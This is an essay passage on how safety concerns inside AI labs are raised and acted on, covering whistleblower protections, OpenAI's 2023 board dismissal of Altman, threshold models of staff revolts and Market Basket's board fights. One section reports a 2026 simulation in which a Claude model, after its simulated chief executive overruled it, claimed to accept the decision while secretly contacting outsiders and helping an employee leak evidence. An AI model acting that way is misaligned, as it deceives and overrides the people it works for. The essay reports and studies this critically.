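| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

Anthropic scored highest because it had stated that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A company scored zero if it hadn't publicly disclosed any such protection, so its private contracts might be better than its score. The scores are weak evidence of what happens when someone complains. OpenAI had one of the better records on paper, but later that year it fired three safety researchers in a dispute over what they could tell outsiders. A better test would be how many reports a lab receives, what it changes as a result, and how many of the people who made the reports still work there a year later.

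### Can an AI system be a whistleblower?

In July 2026 Anthropic published research in which a Claude model continued to act on a safety concern after a simulated version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, overruled it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes the simulation. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas, a place on a fictional Anthropic safety team, and instructions that included doing the right thing "even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety test of a forthcoming model, raised them with the team, and then emailed the simulated Amodei, who had seen the evidence and decided to proceed.

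Atlas replied that it respected the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and helped her leak it. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real workplace.

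An AI system has no standing as a whistleblower under any of these laws, which protect people. A reasonable argument for listening to one anyway is that agents now do so much of the work inside labs that they may come across problems no employee has seen. But a lab can't hold an agent responsible for a false accusation, and someone could feed it fabricated evidence. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, also worried that a model willing to override people for ethical reasons might later do so for selfish ones. Atlas added to that concern by telling its boss it accepted the decision and then working around it.

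A sensible rule would let an agent raise concerns with anyone inside the lab, including the board, but allow only people to report concerns outside it. Atlas followed that rule until it tried to contact the outside researchers. Jenny could have been an ordinary whistleblower if she had taken the evidence to the Attorney General. Under SB 53 she would have needed reasonable cause to believe what she reported, so she would have been wise to check the test results herself before relying on Atlas's account.

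## Removing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, so unlike most whistleblowers he could vote on his own complaint. He took his concerns about Sam Altman to the company's outside directors, and on 17 November he joined them in voting to dismiss Altman. Many of the details emerged through Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, xAI. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, and several of the people involved testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

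### How the board came to have a majority against Altman

Investors had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and the bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he also said that a board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

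The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's company Neuralink. The remaining six were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Washington research centre on technology and security.

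Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but hadn't considered it feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures from the board created that majority, leaving him and the three outside directors with four of the six votes.

This majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever, who thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, supported the idea at one point. Without Toner, the majority would have shrunk to three to two, and one new director friendly to Altman could have ended it.

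Sutskever also had a personal quarrel with Altman. Bloomberg News reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, before Sutskever appealed to the other directors. The demotion gave the directors a reason to check what Sutskever told them, though it can't have caused his complaints if he had already held them for a year.

### The 52-page memo

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo.

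Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed Altman should be dismissed. He also wrote a second memo criticising Brockman.

He sent the first memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he would "find a way to make them disappear". McCauley testified that the outside directors also had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

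The directors' fear that Altman would resist was reasonable. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that after his dismissal he gathered lawyers, former staff, a communications consultant and Airbnb's chief executive to plan his return. With a few weeks' warning, he could have used the same allies to prevent the vote.

But because of the secrecy, the accusations went largely unchecked. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to the people named in the memo. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or to Brad Lightcap, the source of a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran. Sutskever had heard that claim from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people for the directors to question, but he didn't know whether anyone had followed up.

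When the lawyer asked why he hadn't checked, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he now sees secondhand information as a reason to investigate further.

The need for secrecy explains only part of this. Questioning Altman's allies would probably have alerted him, but the directors could have had an outside lawyer go through Murati's messages with her to separate what she had seen from what others had told her. They also had evidence they could verify without asking Murati or anyone else on the staff. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner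 off the board (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

The larger weakness was that Murati, their main source, did not support the dismissal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati testified she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The directors had made her interim chief executive, so they were relying on her to lead the company through a decision she didn't want.

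### The five days

The directors dismissed Altman at about noon on Friday 17 November, with a few minutes' notice. They also removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned as president within hours, and three senior researchers followed, including Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

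By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. The dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

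That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. Toner has denied his account. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. According to other reports, Dario Amodei turned the proposal down.

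OpenAI's lawyer suggested during the deposition that Toner had ties to Anthropic. She had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. This falls far short of showing that she acted for Anthropic. But the directors had considered merging with a competitor, however briefly, and that made it easy for opponents to question their motives.

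On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research team and was ready to hire their colleagues too. Sutskever had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plan.

On Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed it. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that Sutskever "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

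Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, a move he called a "Hail Mary", according to the Observer. At the same trial, he stood by his accusations against Altman. He also had a large financial interest in OpenAI's survival, although he denied having worried about his shares that weekend. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, which makes his testimony against the company's head more credible.

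The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, and Altman and Bret Taylor, the new chair, set out the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an independent review.

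### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

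The review's main conclusion was that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a narrow finding, because very little conduct forces a board to dismiss someone. The summary doesn't address whether Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify the directors' decision, or whether he had lied to them. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat.

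Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions because, according to The New Yorker, the review produced no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding against him would have undone that deal. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, saw no reason to doubt the two men's independence but felt too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

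### What the witnesses said in 2026

At the trial, the former directors explained under oath why they had removed Altman. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley blamed Altman for repeated crises and for a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

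These accounts support one another, but they are not fully independent, because Sutskever's evidence came largely from Murati and the outside directors relied partly on Sutskever's. Several witnesses also had other interests in the outcome. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, and Zilis has four children with Musk. Still, Murati described her own dealings with Altman, and Toner and McCauley described what he had told or failed to tell the board.

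Altman rejected the accusations, telling the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer began the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." He acknowledged having heard that business associates had called him a liar. According to Quartz (2026), he also complained that the directors had given him almost no justification beyond saying he hadn't been forthcoming. WilmerHale's finding that he had no opportunity to respond supports that complaint.

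No court has ruled on whether Altman misled his board. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Was it a safety intervention?

The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with them. News coverage in 2023 often presented the dismissal as a fight over AI safety, and reports soon appeared of a secret breakthrough that had frightened researchers. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Shear, who was briefly chief executive, also denied that a disagreement over safety caused the dismissal.

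Even so, several of the complaints involved safety procedures. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Altman falsely told Murati that lawyers had excused a new model from safety review | Murati's sworn testimony | Whether the model went without a review |
| GPT-4 was deployed in India, which alarmed directors | Press coverage of the trial | How much it influenced the vote |
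| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Sworn testimony from Toner and Zilis | Whether anyone had a duty to tell the board |
| Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner's public statements in 2024 | Which processes, and whether he did so knowingly |
| Researchers wrote to the board about a dangerous discovery called Q* | Press reports from unnamed sources | Whether directors received a letter, and whether it affected them |

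The first claim is the best supported. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she didn't believe him. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Kwon. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before dismissing Altman.

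Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The evidence that Altman misled a colleague about a safety rule is fairly good, but there is no good evidence that an unsafe model reached the public as a result. Schizer, who was asked to assume that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

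The Q* story is the weakest of the five, although it may be the most famous. According to the reports, Q* was a mathematical reasoning project that had reached roughly the level of primary-school pupils, and researchers supposedly sent the board a letter warning about it shortly before the vote. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all testified that the reason for the dismissal was Altman's conduct, and WilmerHale's findings also count against any role for Q*. Somebody may have written a letter, but there is little reason to think it caused the dismissal.

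According to Peters, Murati said her criticism of Altman was entirely about management. The outside directors saw a closer connection between his conduct and safety. OpenAI's structure depended on the board's ability to restrain the business, and the board could do that only if the chief executive told it the truth. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever thought Altman's conduct was bad for any ambitious goal, including building safe AI.

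The dismissal therefore only just fits the definition of an emergency intervention used here. The directors were trying to repair the oversight they would need in a future emergency, and there was no particular model or training run they wanted to halt. This made their position harder to defend. A board that stops a launch can let it go ahead once the tests are finished, but the directors had offered Altman and the staff no comparable way to resolve the problem.

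### The outcome by the four measures

The intervention failed in its aim, because Altman was running the company again within a week. At first he had no seat on the board and an investigation was under way, but both constraints ended in March 2024.

There was probably some real danger that Altman would keep the board from knowing what it needed to know, though that judgment depends on how much of the testimony one believes. Three former directors and the former chief technology officer have described such behaviour under oath. In April 2025 twelve former employees alleged in a court filing that Altman had lied to staff about OpenAI's exit agreements. Altman denies being dishonest, and nobody has shown that the danger led to a safety failure.

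The effect on people and channels was mostly bad. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the risks of more powerful AI, testified that she was concerned their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. Sutskever left in May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). That month OpenAI also dismantled the team he had helped lead, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman would lead a new safety committee. OpenAI dismantled Campbell's team at the end of the year, and she testified that about half its members left the company.

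The failed dismissal does not explain all of this. Sutskever testified that he left because he had an idea better suited to a new company, and Campbell had noticed OpenAI shifting from research towards products over several years. Whatever the causes, the people most likely to challenge Altman on safety had lost much of their influence by the end of 2024.

After the review, OpenAI improved some formal channels. It created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees. These changes might help an ordinary employee with a complaint, but they do less for a director who wants to remove the chief executive and knows that most of the directors who tried in 2023 lost their board seats.

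The board also kept its formal authority through a dispute over the company's structure. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. In October it created a for-profit company in which the nonprofit received 26% and Microsoft 27%. Schizer criticised the nonprofit for giving up value without properly assessing what it got in return, while OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. The board can still dismiss the chief executive, but the restructuring gave outside investors more to lose if it does.

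The removal failed most clearly on acceptance, since about 97% of staff signed the letter. Their signatures don't prove that they trusted Altman, however. Campbell told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati wanted Altman back even though she didn't always believe him. At least some staff were choosing between Altman and the company's collapse, and had no view on whether he had been honest with his directors.

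By the definition used here, the dismissal probably backfired. Altman faced less resistance from his board afterwards, and future directors had reason to be more cautious about challenging him. The hotline and the other reforms count against this conclusion, but they weren't the directors' goal.

### Was the decision right?

One view is that the directors judged Altman correctly but handled his dismissal badly. The sworn testimony has strengthened the case for their judgement since 2023. Their poor handling of the dismissal is hard to dispute, since even Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman, a serious misjudgement by someone who had worked alongside them for years. A few careful conversations with senior staff might have corrected it.

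Others think the decision itself was wrong. The new board concluded this after the review, when it endorsed Altman's return. A more persuasive version of this argument is that Altman did mislead people, but dismissal was the wrong remedy. The directors could have required safety reviewers and lawyers to report to them directly, appointed more independent directors, or opened an investigation and let Altman respond. Murati's position was similar, since she gave the most damaging evidence against him but still wanted him to stay.

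The directors could reply that milder measures depend on the chief executive's cooperation. A rule requiring Altman to inform the board would have achieved little if he ignored it, and an open investigation would have given him time to get a director removed. Direct reporting to the board would have avoided part of this problem, because a reviewer could have told the board about a skipped safety check whatever Altman said. It would also have had a good chance of surviving a dispute with him, because few employees would have threatened to quit over who received a safety report.

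OpenAI's later record can support either side. Under Altman, the company paused its training twice in 2026, which a leader indifferent to safety probably would not have accepted. But earlier that year, executives reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring.

The most pessimistic view is that Altman's dismissal could not have lasted, however the board handled it. He had the loyalty of investors and senior researchers, and Microsoft could offer every employee a job. Better evidence might not have helped much. Murati had seen nearly all the evidence against Altman, because she had supplied most of it, and she still concluded that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him.

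That goes too far, because the directors made avoidable mistakes. They appointed an interim chief executive who disagreed with them, and one of the four directors who had voted for the removal changed sides within three days. A board that had secured a committed successor and a firm majority before acting would have had a much stronger negotiating position. It might still have lost Altman's closest colleagues to Microsoft, and perhaps had to take him back, but it could have held out for more than a review and a few months without a board seat for him.

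## Why a lawful removal can be undone

OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court has found that they broke the company's rules. But they could not keep him out without the cooperation of staff, investors and partners, whom the bylaws did not bind.

One explanation is that the staff of an AI lab hold a veto over its board. The argument has three steps:

1. A lab's value lies mostly in its people, who can leave.
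2. They can leave together if someone will hire them all.
3. So whoever can coordinate their departure can overrule the board.

The first step is more true of labs than of most companies, but it is exaggerated. If every researcher had left OpenAI in November 2023, the company would still have owned its trained models and could have sold access to them for a while. But it would have lost most of its ability to build better ones, which investors were paying for. A lab might survive a walkout for longer today because AI agents do much of the research and engineering, though people still have to direct them.

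Microsoft's offer met the second condition in 2023. Few other companies could have made such an offer, because it required enough money to hire hundreds of researchers and enough computing power for their work.

The third step depends on somebody getting employees to leave together. This is difficult because an employee who would leave with 700 colleagues may be unwilling to leave with two.

### How one person can decide whether a revolt happens

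In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of such choices. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter applied the model to strikes, among other things. Because teachers without tenure are more vulnerable, he expected them to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

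His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to 100 employees deciding whether to sign a letter threatening to resign. Suppose their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 signs unprompted. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

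If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still signs, but nobody else will act on a single signature, so the letter ends with one name. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. If the missing threshold were 50 instead, the letter would stop at 50 names.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by step *t*. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step, so *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has then already joined.

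Granovetter warned against using a crowd's behavior to infer what its members want. The two groups of 100 are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as united and the other as loyal to the board with a single troublemaker. The same caution applies to the OpenAI staff letter, which many people may have signed mainly to avoid being left behind.

The model implies that the first few departures after a board removes a leader matter far more than the next few hundred. At OpenAI, Brockman and three senior researchers publicly resigned on the first day. Persuading one or two of them to wait might have slowed the revolt, but the directors would have needed reasons they could share with them immediately.

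An outside job offer can also restart a stalled revolt. In the second group of 100, suppose an offer makes quitting slightly safer and lowers every threshold above 0 by one. Two people now have a threshold of 1, which closes the gap, so all 100 sign. Microsoft's offer probably had a much larger effect than that.

The model makes revolts look more fragile than they are, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people sometimes join early, hold back or drop out. Each person takes part with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))), where *T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the percentage already taking part. A lower *m* means more randomness. With *m* at 0.2, one of the lower levels in the paper, each person with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of signing after seeing one signature. The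 chance that at least one of the two people with that threshold signs is about 70%, before counting anyone else. One missing person is therefore much less likely to stop the letter.

They also found that a large group can start moving without a natural instigator, since somebody is likely to act out of character. So it is risky for a board to rely on winning over the obvious ringleaders. But nobody has measured the thresholds of a lab's staff, so the model is more useful for explaining how a revolt can surprise a board than for predicting one.

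### The University of Virginia, 2012

On 10 June 2012 the University of Virginia announced that Teresa Sullivan, its president for less than two years, would step down. Two days earlier Helen Dragas, who chaired the governing board, had told Sullivan that she had the votes to remove her. Dragas had approached board members separately, and the full board had not met to discuss the removal. In public she gave general reasons, mainly that the university needed to change faster.

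The faculty senate declared no confidence in the board's leaders. On 18 June about 2,000 people gathered on campus while the board met. The board chose Carl Zeithaml, dean of the university's commerce school, as interim president, but he stepped back within days. Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, then announced that he would ask every member to resign unless they settled the dispute at their next meeting. On 26 June the board voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan, who stayed until 2018.

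The dispute was about strategy, not safety, but it weakens the second step of the argument. Professors can't easily change universities in two weeks, and nobody had offered to hire them together. They could still make the university hard to govern, and the governor, who had power over the board's membership, forced the board to decide quickly. Nobody had that power over OpenAI's board in 2023.

### Market Basket, 2014

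Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, belongs to the Demoulas family. In June 2014 its board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, after a relative switched sides and gave his cousins control. The board accused him of failing to provide information and to meet directors when asked, a reason similar to the one OpenAI's directors gave nine years later.

Market Basket's board was warned against removing its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) reports that when the board first considered it in July 2013, nearly every store director wrote to say that his removal would seriously damage the company. More than a thousand supporters stood outside the meeting. The board restricted his powers instead, then dismissed him 11 months later. It also fired two of his senior executives by email, and two more quit within 24 hours.

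The walkout began on 18 July, three and a half weeks after the dismissal. Most of the 200 head-office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers stopped work. Together they were only about 2% of the company's 25,000 employees, but the stores depended on them for deliveries. The board fired eight managers it believed were leading the protest, but the protest continued. Store workers picketed in their own time and asked customers to shop elsewhere, and some suppliers stopped deliveries.

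Nobody hired the strikers, and they went six weeks without pay. After three weeks, an online appeal had raised just $93,000 for the warehouse workers and drivers. The company also owned a great deal of property, so most of its value wasn't in its people. A small group could still stop the business because its members couldn't be replaced quickly and were willing to bear the cost.

Demoulas had more to do with the revolt than he admits. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a later lawsuit over the company, the judge found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if he were fired (Laster, 2026). The judge compared him to Henry II, whose knights killed Thomas Becket though he never ordered it.

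The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August, Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive. Unlike the boards at Virginia and OpenAI, this one was overruled by a change of ownership. The sale also suited the cousins, who had wanted to sell shares since 2010.

### Market Basket, 2025

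That deal left the sisters with about 60% of the company, and they soon had complaints of their own. Between 2019 and 2023 they added three outside directors to the five-member board. Demoulas refused to give the first two his phone number and told the third not to "fraternize with nonworking shareholders".

In August 2024 the directors gave him a written list of proposals. They wanted budgets, a vote on projects costing more than $10 million, meetings with other managers, a successor from outside his own family and no celebration of the 2014 boycott. He made no real progress on any of them. The following January he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him, and two said they might.

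The directors then approached a possible interim chief executive and asked a retired manager whether staff would walk out. In April 2025 they heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Jay Hachigian, one of the three directors, later conceded that he had not tried to verify these reports. The directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded the one director they expected to warn Demoulas.

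On 28 May the directors suspended Demoulas, his lieutenants and his children with pay, and opened an investigation. The investigators interviewed 24 current and former employees and concluded on 2 September that Demoulas had condoned, and probably organised, a plan for another walkout. They worked for the law firm that was already advising the directors, so they weren't independent, but Laster noted that Demoulas and his lawyers never disputed the findings. After mediation failed, the board dismissed him on 9 September.

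| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Dismissal | Paid suspension, with dismissal 15 weeks later |
| His closest allies | Two fired by email; others quit in protest | Suspended with pay on the same day |
| Who ran the company | Two executives from outside | Existing managers, then the finance chief |
| Majority owners | Cousins who were willing to sell | Sisters, at least two of whom said they would not sell |
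| Staff | Six-week walkout | Kept working |

His supporters did try to fight back. They ran a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, which led to death threats. Two suspended executives visited more than 25 company sites to rally staff until a court ordered them to stop. In August, a former insurance executive called for a boycott in The Boston Globe. But GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025) reported that eight weeks after the suspension, even the two executives, by then fired, said only that boycotting was a matter of personal choice. In December, The Salem News (2025) found the flagship store crowded and quoted a shopper who had noticed that employees stayed at work this time.

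The suspension probably helped in two ways. It left open whether Demoulas would return, so supporters had no single moment to rally around. It also separated his lieutenants from the staff before a protest began, which in the threshold model is like removing the people who would sign first. Firing allies in 2014 had provoked more departures, so the timing and the softer treatment may both have mattered.

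The board also gave ordinary workers less to fear. It promised that wages, benefits and profit-sharing would not be immediately affected, according to Ocean State Media's *Market Basket CEO on Paid Leave Over Allegedly Plotting Work Stoppage*. Steven Collins, another director, told Wallack (2025) that the fight was about "one individual" and did not involve most workers. Some workers were still anxious. A stocker in New Hampshire told the Concord Monitor (2025) that she had panicked at the news, and her roommate, who also worked at the store, had been laid off during the 2014 turmoil. Memories of 2014 could make people slower to join a second revolt.

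Having managers ready to take over probably made less difference. The stores kept running, although *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) reported two weeks into the suspension that no clear leader had emerged and that two Demoulas supporters at headquarters found the work confusing and stressful.

Ownership may best explain the difference between 2014 and 2025. In 2014 a walkout could push reluctant owners into a sale they had long considered. In 2025 Demoulas held about 28% of the shares and had nobody to buy out, so a walkout would have harmed the company without offering an obvious way to bring him back. The comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from that of the other differences. Perhaps nobody would have walked out whatever the directors did, as the executives who denied any plan for a walkout maintained.

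The courts confirmed the outcome but can't have caused it, because Laster ruled in April 2026, nearly 11 months after the suspension. By then nobody disputed that the board had the legal power to dismiss Demoulas. Demoulas argued that the directors had acted in bad faith for his sisters' benefit, and Laster rejected this. The law firm Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) concludes from the case that boards may act on a credible risk without investigating every rumour. They need not give a chief executive enough warning to block his own removal, but they must not actively deceive him.

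In June 2026 Demoulas decided not to appeal, according to Boston 25 News (2026), but his spokesperson promised that he would keep trying "to set right what has gone so wrong here". The removal has held so far, and Laster found that the company was performing well without Demoulas.

These cases suggest a weaker version of the argument about staff. To undo a removal, workers need to make the decision too damaging for the people who control the company, and those people need some way to back down. The workers don't need to have a new employer or account for most of the company's value. A popular leader who can organise a protest has a strong bargaining position but not a veto.

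### Who could stop a frontier lab today

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, appoints and can replace the business's directors, who can dismiss Altman. But when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation was poorly placed to act as a separate check.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee oversees safety in model development and release. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the company's own rules would allow the release.

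The power to block a launch would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran largely on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee could presumably demand changes to training as well, but the terms do not spell out a power to halt it. OpenAI's management ordered the two pauses in 2026, so the pauses do not show what would happen if the committee wanted a halt and Altman refused.

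Anthropic divides control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. Fortune reported that the company's October 2026 filing to go public also describes a single share, held through the seven co-founders' company, with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders would have almost no control.

On paper, directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss Dario Amodei or stop a training run, and the founders could not simply vote those directors out. A buyout like Market Basket's would not end the Trust's power either, because that power doesn't come from owning shares. But the Trust's powers can be amended, so the strength of this arrangement depends largely on who can change them and how quickly.

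The founders also have influence that filings can't measure. If the board dismissed Amodei, who is one of them, the others could leave in protest and encourage staff to follow. But they could lose their voting control, which ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. That might discourage a mass departure, though three could stay behind and keep the vote.

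A removal at either lab would differ from the one in 2023 in some ways that make it easier to undo and others that make it harder. OpenAI now employs thousands of people, and by Macy and Evtushenko's reasoning a larger workforce is more likely to produce an unexpected first mover. Staff would also have more AI companies to go to, including those that Murati and Sutskever founded. But more than 1,100 lab employees have asked for help in slowing AI development, so a board that acted on clear evidence of danger might have the support of many of them.

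There is no public case yet of the Trust removing a chief executive, or of OpenAI's committee stopping a release that management wanted. It is also unclear how quickly a halt ordered by either body would take effect. Even though OpenAI's leaders wanted the dangerous models shut down in July 2026, staff were still finding running copies ten days after the first stop.

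## Resignations and joint letters

Employees who can't stop the work or remove the person in charge can still quit or join colleagues in a public appeal. Neither directly stops the work, so the effect depends on whether other people believe the warning and act on it.

### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman observed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. They would also have complained most effectively, so the decline may speed up once they have gone. He thought complaints carried more weight when the people making them could credibly leave.

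Leaving doesn't always get a person away from the problem. Hirschman gave the example of a parent who moves a child to a private school but still lives among people educated in the public schools. A researcher who quits a lab likewise still has to live with whatever the lab builds, which is a good reason to keep arguing from outside.

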